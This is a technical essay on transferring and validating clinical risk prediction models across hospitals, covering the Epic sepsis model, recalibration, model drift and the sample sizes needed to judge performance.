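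S-PATH is partly local, because one of its inputs is the hospital's own past transfusion rate for the procedure. If one hospital has transfused 5% of its knee replacement patients and another 1%, two identical patients will get different predictions at the two hospitals. The input corrects for differences in local practice, much as a separate intercept for each procedure would. It also adjusts to changes over time if the hospital updates the rates. Lou and colleagues used rates from 2016 to 2019 and required at least 50 past cases for each rate, which excluded only 2% of operations.

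Few other models have an input as convenient as a hospital's own transfusion rate for each procedure. Hospitals already know how often they transfuse, and many procedures are common enough for a stable rate. Deaths are far rarer, so a hospital's own death rate for each procedure would be mostly noise. The study also included few small hospitals. None had fewer than 100 beds, the median hospital did about 31,500 operations a year, and the model's performance varied more at hospitals with fewer operations. The study therefore gives little information about how well the model would work at small hospitals, which most need to borrow data from others.

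### Mount Sinai's own model and the national score

American heart surgeons commonly use risk scores from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, regressions fitted to national data for particular operations. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built their own model from 6,392 heart operations between 2011 and 2016, after which 193 patients died. They began with about 4,000 variables from the hospital's electronic records and ended with 336, using decision trees. On 1,279 held-out patients, 39 of whom died, the model had an AUROC of 0.978.

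It had a higher AUROC than the Society's score for all five types of operation that the researchers could compare. For coronary bypass surgery, its AUROC was 1.000 and the Society's was 0.580, but only two of the bypass patients in that comparison died. For aortic valve replacement combined with a bypass, its AUROC was 0.939 and the Society's was 0.894.

The result is often the kind that people cite for training models locally. But the two models differ in both their patients and their variables, so the comparison fills only two of the four cells below:

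| | Trained on national patients | Trained on Mount Sinai patients |
|---|---|---|
| Society's variables | The national score | Not tested |
| 336 hospital variables | Not possible, since the registry lacks them | Mount Sinai's model |

The top right cell would separate the two effects. If a model trained on local patients with the Society's variables did about as well as the full model, the benefit would come from local patients. If it did no better than the national score, the benefit would come from the extra variables. The type of model would also have to stay the same, because decision trees can find patterns that a plain regression misses. Evidence from other studies suggests that both effects can matter. Another group's decision trees, trained on 11,190 patients at one hospital with only the Society's variables, also beat the national score. At the largest hospital that Wiens and colleagues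 studied, missing variables accounted for a little over half of the ported model's deficit.

Another reason to be careful with the figure of 0.978 is that one of the model's 15 most important variables was an administrative code for acute kidney failure. The researchers say they used only information from before surgery, but hospitals usually assign such codes after discharge. If some of the codes recorded kidney failure that the operation caused, the model was partly using the outcome to predict itself, and it would lose much of its accuracy when a surgeon used it before an operation.

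The local model has the separate advantage of covering more patients. The Society's scores were available for only 4,487 of the 6,392 patients, because many had operations or combinations of operations that the scores do not cover.

Clinicians at the University of Florida preferred the NSQIP calculator to their own model, which was trained at a single institution, partly because researchers had tested the calculator at many hospitals. Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026), in *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, therefore rebuilt the local model on 508,097 hospital stays at 14 Florida institutions, dropping variables that were not routinely available or would not generalise. The new model had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95, against 0.82 to 0.91 for the old one, although the patients and some of the outcome definitions differed. Adding back the surgeon's identity,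 which only has meaning locally, hardly changed these figures. Ren and colleagues tested the model on later patients from the same network, so they have not shown how it would perform at hospitals outside that network. They also found that it was less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals, a group Eckert also had trouble with at trauma centres.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, released a model that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model was a penalised logistic regression with the same coefficients at every hospital, which makes this one of the largest recorded cases of porting.

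Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines later checks by outside researchers, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and gives an average of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Little of the variation between the results was due to chance, and the AUROC at a single hospital can fall well outside the interval for the average. The outside estimates ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

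Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several causes. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected a decision they had made. How closely it reflected that decision would depend on how quickly doctors at each hospital acted.

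In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses decision trees and trains on each hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong and colleagues tested both on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned the second version locally:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC, version 2 | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
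|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the same patients, and the second did better at every site. Epic introduced local training at the same time as it changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that they could not test the second version without local training, because every site had trained it locally. The study supports switching to the new version, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from local training.

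Even after tuning, the model's scores were not comparable across hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to flag patients who scored 14 or more, while Emory would have to flag only those who scored 37 or more. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught far fewer cases. The differences in AUROC probably have more to do with the patients than with the tuning. Sepsis already present when patients arrive at the emergency department is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay, and the two sites with the fewest cases present on arrival had the lowest AUROCs.

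The figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the model alone would give no usable warning for almost a third of sepsis cases.

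### When staff act on the predictions

All of these checks compare predictions with outcomes that the predictions may have changed. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death, and the hospital sends them all to intensive care, which halves their risk. Fifteen die instead of 30, so the O/E ratio is 0.5 and the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. If the hospital then recalibrates the model, similar patients will get a prediction of 15% the next year. If the cut-off for intensive care is 20%, they will stay on the ward, and 30 of every 100 will die. The original prediction was correct for patients who don't get intensive care, and staff need that risk to decide whom to send there.

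The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient may count as a correct prediction, even if the doctor would otherwise have done neither and the patient would have recovered. The effect here was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals adopted the new version, and they had already been using alerts from the old one. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without anyone seeing the scores, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

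A silent run gives a clean measure of a model's accuracy but doesn't show whether the model helps patients. To learn that, a hospital needs to compare patients whose doctors see the predictions with similar patients whose doctors don't, ideally by choosing at random which wards or patients the model is used for. None of the studies above did this. Lou and colleagues, for example, estimated that S-PATH would have saved 631,655 blood tests, but they assumed that every doctor would have followed its recommendation and had no reliable data on which tests doctors had actually ordered.

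### Models that go out of date

A hospital's past patients are also a source population, and they can differ from its current patients. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) trained a model on University of Kansas Medical Center patients from 2010 and 2011 to predict acute kidney injury in hospital. For each year from 2012 to 2017, they compared using the old model unchanged, training a new one on that year's patients, and combining the two. To combine them, they continued training the old model on the new patients, trained a separate new model, and used logistic regression to weight the two models' predictions.

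The old model fell further behind each year, although a new model trained on all the available data never beat it by more than 0.051 in AUROC. With only a quarter of each year's training data, the better choice depended on the outcome and the year:

| Outcome | Approximate cases in a quarter of one year's training data | Better of the old and new models |
|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | 500 | Old model to 2014, new model from 2015 |
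| Moderate or severe | 75–95 | Old model in 2012, new model from 2013 |
| Severe | 30–50 | Old model to 2014, about equal from 2015 |

Whether a new model beats the old one seems to depend as much on how quickly the old model goes out of date as on the number of new cases, and that speed differs between outcomes even at a single hospital. A new model with 75 moderate or severe cases did better than the old one in 2013, while a new model with about 500 cases of any kidney injury did not. The combined model had the highest AUROC throughout. For any kidney injury, with a quarter of the data, its AUROC averaged 0.02 above the old model's and 0.03 above the new one's.

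The study has two limitations. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the new models on patients from the same year, but a hospital would have to train on last year's patients and predict for this year's. They also reported only the AUROC, which does not measure calibration, although the rate of kidney injury fell from 16.9% in 2010 to 12.8% in 2017. If the patients were otherwise similar, the old model would have predicted about a third too many cases by 2017. Recalibrating the old model's intercept each year would have been a simple fourth option, and the study does not show whether the combination would have been better calibrated than that.

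Waiting for outcomes can delay the discovery that a model has gone wrong. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested a way to detect problems earlier, using the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Without using outcomes, their monitor tested whether the model's predictions for patients from the latest 14 days differed from its predictions for earlier patients.

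One hospital began ordering two blood tests less often, one for heart strain and one for clotting. The monitor detected both changes, and the model's AUROC for patients with lung disease fell by 0.12. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the monitor did not detect the change. A change in how often doctors order a test can therefore matter more than a change in the test itself, perhaps because an order reflects what the doctor suspects.

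A monitor that tracks a model's predictions can detect a change in the patients or in how the hospital records their data. It would miss the change if only the baseline risk or the relationship between predictors and outcomes shifted, because the predictions would stay the same. The hospital has to count outcomes to find those shifts.

Subasri and colleagues also updated the model whenever the monitor detected a shift, which worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best version used the latest 60 days of data. They report that, during the Covid-19 pandemic, updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. This figure is hard to believe because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, yet the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses they describe. It is plausible that updating helped,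 but a hospital should not expect a gain nearly that large.

Models trained at the five academic hospitals worked at the two community hospitals, but models trained at the community hospitals did worse at the academic ones. Fine-tuning on more community patients steadily lowered performance at the academic hospitals. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe this asymmetry in theory.

### The case against automatic recalibration

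If a hospital finds an O/E ratio of 1.5, it can correct the predictions in an afternoon by shifting the intercept. *Against reflexive recalibration* argues that it should first find out why the ratio is off, because different causes call for different responses. The examples in this table come mainly from that paper, and the responses are what each cause seems to require:

| Cause | Example | Sensible response |
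|---|---|---|
| Care is better or worse | A delirium model overestimated risk in intensive care units that sedated patients differently | Correct the risks that patients hear, but judge the hospital's care against the uncorrected model |
| Staff record things differently | A screening trial noted every family history of prostate cancer, while clinics may note only the striking ones | Match the definitions, or refit that one coefficient |
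| Patients are sicker in ways the model cannot detect | A model of irregular heartbeat from the general community underestimated risk in stroke patients at a teaching hospital | Add the missing variable if possible, and otherwise correct the intercept |
| Medicine has changed | Doctors began taking 12 samples in a prostate biopsy instead of six, and found more cancer | Rebuild the model on recent patients |

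Recalibrating a registry model can hide a problem in a hospital's records. The registry model used earlier gives a 78-year-old a 4.3% risk of death without heart failure and 8.3% with it. Suppose half of a hospital's 78-year-olds have heart failure but its staff never record it. The model predicts 4.3% for all of them, but 6.3% die, so the O/E ratio is about 1.5. Recalibrating the intercept raises every prediction to 6.3% and brings the ratio to 1, but the prediction is too low for every patient with heart failure and too high for every patient without it. Recording heart failure properly would fix both errors, but the high ratio was the only sign of the problem, and recalibration has removed it.

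*Against reflexive recalibration* gives another example. Two hospitals grade tumours differently, and the second recalibrates the first one's model of cancer recurrence. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's grading method, the original model will soon be the better one there. The paper also argues that checking every model at every site is impractical, because about 5,000 American hospitals have intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds. Knowing why a model fails in one kind of hospital helps others without a new study at each.

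The counterargument is that patients need accurate risk estimates now. The same paper describes a heart attack model that predicts risks 20 times too low, so that a patient with a 40% risk hears 2% and forgoes treatment that would help. An investigation may take months, and a small hospital may never have enough cases to identify a cause. Meanwhile, the surgeon has to give the next patient a number, and that patient faces the hospital's actual risk whatever the cause of the gap. *Against reflexive recalibration* accepts some of this. It does not oppose recalibration itself, and it says that even partly understanding the cause is useful.

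The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of the same model. A hospital can correct the risks it quotes to patients straight away, provided its observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is clearly different from 1, and keep the uncorrected predictions for monitoring its care. If it used corrected predictions for monitoring, any excess deaths would raise the expected number, and the hospital would appear to be doing as well as expected. It should also look for the cause of the difference, and withdraw the correction if that cause goes away.

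The exception is a model whose predictions already decide who gets treated. A low O/E ratio may then mean that the treatment is working, and correcting the model immediately could take treatment away from patients who need it. The hospital should investigate the cause before changing the model.

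## How much local data it takes to judge a transferred model

A hospital needs local outcomes to tell whether a model's O/E ratio is clearly different from 1, or whether one model predicts better than another. A hospital that uses outside data because it has too few deaths to train a model usually has too few to test one.

### What 22 deaths can show

The Danish trauma study by Millarch and colleagues had a test set of 307 patients, of whom 22 died. Suppose a hospital tests a ported model on that many patients and finds an AUROC of 0.80. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives the standard error (SE):

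SE² = [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D × S)

Here A is the AUROC, D the number of patients who died and S the number who survived. Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two patients who died both score above one survivor. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the chance that one patient who died scores above two survivors. With A = 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so

SE² = (0.16 + 21 × 0.0267 + 284 × 0.0711) / (22 × 285) = 0.00334

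The standard error is 0.058, so the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.058, or 0.69 to 0.91. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths. With ten times as many survivors and the same 22 deaths, the interval would still be 0.69 to 0.91. The formula also reproduces the interval that Millarch and colleagues report for TRISS, the standard trauma score (0.751 to 0.955, around an AUROC of 0.853).

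For the O/E ratio, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, give the usual approximation:

variance of log(O/E) = (1 − r) / O

where O is the number of observed deaths and r is the share of patients who died. With 22 deaths this is 0.928 / 22 = 0.042, a standard error of 0.205. A ratio of exactly 1.0 therefore has an interval of 0.67 to 1.50. (Treating the deaths as a Poisson count, without the approximation, gives 0.63 to 1.51.) Even if the model predicted exactly 22 deaths, the true average risk of such patients could be anywhere from about 4.8% to 10.7%.

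The next table applies both formulas to larger samples with the same death rate.

| Deaths | Patients | Interval for an AUROC of 0.80 | Interval for an O/E ratio of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 307 | 0.69–0.91 | 0.67–1.50 |
| 50 | 700 | 0.72–0.88 | 0.77–1.31 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.83–1.21 |
| 200 | 2,800 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.88–1.14 |
| 400 | 5,600 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.91–1.10 |

The hospital needs about 310 deaths for the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.80 to exclude 0.83. With that many deaths, it would still miss a real difference of this size about half the time, and it needs about 620 for an 80% chance of detecting one. To tell an O/E ratio of 1.0 from 1.2, the corresponding numbers are about 110 and 220 deaths.

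Those AUROC figures are for comparing one model with a fixed target. When a hospital tests two models on the same patients, much of the chance error is common to both and cancels. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the hospital needs about 240 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.83. That is more than in the theoretical example, where a local model with 21 coefficients caught up with the registry model at about 178 deaths.

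An average NSQIP site, with under 1,500 operations a year and a death rate of 1%, would need about 16 years to collect enough deaths to detect an O/E ratio of 1.2 reliably. By then its patients and its care would have changed. A small sample can still reveal a large error. If a model predicted half as many deaths as it should, a test on a sample with 22 deaths would detect this about nine times in ten.

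### The dispute over checks at one hospital

Many published checks of the NSQIP calculator are too small for modest differences to mean much. In *An Examination of American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accuracy*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2017) investigated why outside studies tended to find the calculator inadequate when large internal studies had found it accurate. They simulated three features of the outside studies (few patients, similar patients and few hospitals) and found that each could make an accurate calculator seem inaccurate. They also argued that beating the calculator with extra variables is beside the point, because it is meant to cover many kinds of surgery using easily obtained information.

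Few studies meet the conditions that researchers have since set for judging a transferred model. *Predicting complications of major head and neck oncological surgery* lists these as more than one centre, at least 100 patients with the outcome, and a varied group of patients. Its own data came from 107 patients at one Canadian centre, and 27 of them had complications. Small studies continue to appear, such as *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Ergin, Ergin and colleagues, 2026), which tested the calculator on 198 emergency operations for bowel cancer.

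The objection about sample size is sound. The other two matter less to a hospital that wants to know about its own patients. A narrow case mix lowers the AUROC of even a correct model, but the hospital can still check calibration. Data from one hospital cannot show how the calculator performs elsewhere, but the hospital does not need to know that to judge the calculator for its own use. The College's researchers told HealthLeaders that the calculator gives an estimate for the average NSQIP hospital and that none of the institutions studied was likely to be precisely average. They were defending the calculator against a general charge of inaccuracy, but their point also implies that a given hospital's risks may differ from the predictions.

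Outside researchers also have trouble meeting the College's standard. *Applicability of the surgical risk calculator by the American College of Surgeons*, a German study of patients who had the whole pancreas removed, notes that 100 events at a rate of 4% require 2,500 patients. The College has refused requests to publish the detailed model, so researchers must use the web calculator. The study questions whether outsiders can check the model adequately, and the editorial *Risk Prediction Tools* makes a similar complaint. If the College released the equations, researchers could test them on hundreds of thousands of patients, and a hospital could run them on all its past operations in minutes.

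### Current guidance on sample size

The usual rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call this a starting point but recommend a sample size calculation for each model and setting. The analyst states the expected event rate, AUROC and spread of predicted risks, decides how narrow the confidence interval for each performance measure should be, and uses the largest sample size that any measure requires.

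Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with Covid-19 will deteriorate, which 43% were expected to do:

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% risk cut-off | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |
| O/E ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

(Net benefit measures how useful the model's decisions are at a given cut-off, with a penalty for false alarms. The figures here are for a standardised version.)

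The calibration slope needs the most data to estimate, and a hospital would want it before deciding whether to recalibrate the spread of the predicted risks as well as their level. In simulations of a model for blood clots, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that 100 events gave an average interval 0.09 wide for the AUROC but 0.46 wide for the slope. Doubling the events narrowed the slope's interval only to 0.33. A hospital whose patients all have similar risks needs even more data, because the slope is harder to estimate from a narrow range of risks.

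Riley and colleagues also show that testing a model on too few patients can be badly misleading. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the calibration curves gave observed risks from about 0% to 30%. With 949 patients per study, the curves mostly stayed within a band 5 to 15 percentage points wide.

Their target widths suit a common outcome but would be too strict for a rare one. They chose a width of 0.22 for the O/E ratio because it meant an error of about 5 percentage points in a 43% risk. For a 1% risk of death, the same width means an error of about 0.1 points and would require about 32,000 operations. With 22 deaths at that rate, the interval would be 0.66 to 1.52, which puts the average risk between 0.7% and 1.5%. That may be precise enough for a conversation about consent, but not for grading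 the hospital's care. A hospital with a fixed set of records can do the calculation in reverse to find out beforehand how wide its intervals will be.

All these intervals treat the model as fixed, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that it would have come out differently if built from another sample of patients. They built a model of death after a heart attack from 1,231 patients in one region, of whom 99 died, and tested it on 1,717 in another, of whom 95 died. The O/E ratio was 0.76, with an ordinary interval of 0.63 to 0.92. Allowing for uncertainty in the model widened the interval to 0.57 to 1.02, so it was no longer clear that the model overestimated risk.

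A hospital deciding whether to use a particular model this year needs the ordinary interval, because it will use only that model. The wider interval matters if the hospital plans to refit the model regularly. It should matter much more for a model trained only on local data than for one trained on millions of registry patients, which would hardly change if refitted on a new sample.

### Picking the best of many models

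A hospital that tries several models on the same 307 patients and reports the best score will tend to overstate that model's performance. If every model has a true AUROC of 0.80 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, chance alone will raise the best score to about 0.81 on average with two models, 0.84 with ten, and 0.86 with 51, the number that Millarch and colleagues tried for predicting death.

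*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns that the best-scoring model's performance can be greatly overestimated when many candidates are compared on fewer than a few hundred patients. The same bias arises when choosing settings that look routine, such as the penalty strength, the variables or how to fill in missing values. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) finds that the bias is negligible with two candidates but grows with the number compared. A hospital with few deaths should therefore choose two or three sensible options in advance, such as the transferred model, the same model with a new intercept and a penalised local regression.

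A small dataset can provide little evidence about which type of model is best. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) developed a calculator for gynaecological cancer surgery from 1,811 patients, 24 of whom died within 30 days. The average AUROC was 0.702 for logistic regression, 0.710 for a support vector machine and 0.712 for a random forest. The interval for logistic regression ran from 0.385 to 0.928, so the differences between the three are too small to rank them.

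If the hospital compares many options, it can resample the whole procedure to estimate how much the best model's score overstates its performance. It draws a new sample of the same size from its own patients, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It repeats every step on that sample, including the choice of the best model, and scores the chosen model on the patients left out. The average score over several hundred repetitions estimates how well the whole procedure performs. Resampling only the winning model would leave out the effect of having chosen it.

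Nested cross-validation does the same job by choosing the model on one part of the data and scoring it on another, in rotation. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* reports an AUROC of 0.814 for death in hospital with this method, compared with 0.818 to 0.821 for simpler methods. The gap is small because the data included 4,320 deaths.

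Setting aside one test set is a poor use of a small sample. In *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) compared ways to estimate the AUROC, using records of pregnancies and screening for Down syndrome. Estimates from a single split of the data were biased, less accurate or both, while those from repeated cross-validation and bootstrapping were unbiased. In *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, Rink and Brannath (2022) include several promising models in the final test and lower the confidence bounds to account for choosing among them. In small samples, this led to better models than choosing one candidate beforehand.

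Resampling cannot show how well a model will perform next year, because every resampled patient comes from the same period. A hospital should also test the chosen model on later patients, without using those patients to choose a different model, even though the result will be imprecise.

### Choosing how far to update

A hospital also makes a selection when it decides whether to leave a ported model alone, recalibrate it or refit it. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, offer a rule for this. It uses likelihood ratio tests, which measure how much better one version of a model fits the local patients than another, and compares the improvement with what chance would produce from the extra coefficients. For a model with p predictor coefficients, the steps are:

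1. Test the fully refitted model against the original, with p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, test the refitted model against the original with a new intercept, with p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, test the refitted model against the original with a new intercept and slope, with p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, change those two numbers. If it is, use the refitted model.

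Testing in this order keeps the chance of updating a model that needs no update close to the chosen level, usually 5%. Running each test separately and accepting any significant result would raise that chance.

Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three models, using all the local patients and then smaller samples of them:

| | Slow-growing prostate cancer | Death after head injury | Serious infection in feverish children |
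|---|---|---|---|
| Local patients | 278 | 822 | 2,019 |
| Patients with the outcome | 136 | 281 | 223 |
| Choice with all patients | New intercept | Refit | Refit |
| Choice with small samples | New intercept | Mostly original or recalibrated | Original 65%, refit 30% |
| AUROC, original and refitted | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.77 |

For prostate cancer, refitting the model improved the fit by 7.3 on the test's scale compared with changing the intercept, when chance alone would give about 7. Refitting would have done harm, because the refitted model's calibration slope, corrected for overfitting, was 0.86 with all 278 patients and 0.76 with the first 100. The head injury model did not need a new intercept, although 34% of local patients died compared with 24% of the original patients. The local patients were presumably sicker in ways the model already took into account, so comparing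 death rates alone would have suggested an unnecessary correction.

In the other two examples, the procedure selected refitting with all the data, but this raised the AUROC by only 0.01. With enough patients, a test will detect differences too small to matter much.

The procedure has the opposite problem when a hospital has few deaths and the model has many coefficients. In the earlier example, a registry model expected 40 deaths among 1,000 patients and 60 occurred. Changing the intercept improves the fit by about 10, which is highly significant by itself (p ≈ 0.001). But if the model has 20 predictors, the first step tests all 21 coefficients together and requires an improvement of 32.7. If the other coefficients are right, refitting them will add about 20 by chance, for a total near 30. The procedure would then keep the uncorrected model about two times in three, even though the O/E ratio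 is 1.5. A small hospital can avoid this by deciding beforehand to recalibrate at most the intercept and slope, which lowers the improvement required in the first step to 6.0.

The procedure also suits repeated checks. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, which allowed updates as often as every quarter, the procedure changed the model less often than strategies that always recalibrated or refitted it. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* used the procedure to choose how to update two models for heart valve patients in a Dutch registry, and tested the updated models on later patients.

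### Estimating performance before any outcomes

A hospital with no outcome data can still estimate how a model will perform there if it assumes that its patients have the same risks as similar patients in the source data. In the retirement-town example, the hospital can apply the registry's death rate for each age group to its own age mix and divide the result by the model's average prediction, which gives the O/E ratio of 1.19.

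Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this idea to many variables and any measure of error that averages over patients. Their method also deals with outcomes that the source hospital recorded for only some patients, for example because doctors ordered the relevant blood test only when they suspected a problem. In outline:

estimated error at the target = average of μ(x) over target patients + average of w(x) × (L − μ(x)) over source patients

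L is the model's actual error on a source patient, and μ(x) is the error that a second model predicts for a patient with characteristics x. The weight w(x) is the density ratio described earlier, divided by the chance that the source hospital recorded the outcome for such a patient. The second average, in which patients without a recorded outcome count as zero, corrects mistakes in μ, so small errors in μ and in the weights largely cancel.

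Ulichney and Coston trained models at one intensive care unit in eICU and estimated their error at three hospitals whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. They first used real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes, so that they knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals, while methods that corrected only for different patients or only for missing outcomes could be far from the true error. They then used real blood test results as outcomes. The estimated error varied widely between hospitals for low blood oxygen and a marker of heart failure, but nobody could check these estimates because patients who had not had the tests had no recorded outcome.

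The experiments measured error as the average absolute gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), a measure that would mislead a hospital that used it. If every patient has a 10% risk, a model that predicts 10% has an average error of 0.18, while a model that predicts 0% has an average error of 0.10, so the wrong model looks better. The method accepts other measures, such as squared error, which does not have this flaw.

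The larger difficulty is the assumption that the two hospitals differ only by covariate shift. This was true of the simulated outcomes because the same formula generated them everywhere. When Ulichney and Coston broke the assumption in a separate simulation, every method they compared became more biased as the difference grew. They also note that the assumption cannot be tested with the data their method uses. It means assuming there is no baseline shift or relationship shift, which are what a hospital most needs to check for.

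Suppose patients at the retirement-town hospital have double the odds of death of registry patients of the same age. About 15.6% of them will die, and the true O/E ratio will be 2.2, but the estimate made without outcomes will still be 1.19. That estimate is still a useful baseline for real outcomes, because it separates the error due to the hospital's age mix from the rest. The hospital would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting the gap between 1.19 and 2.2 after only about 140 operations and 22 deaths.
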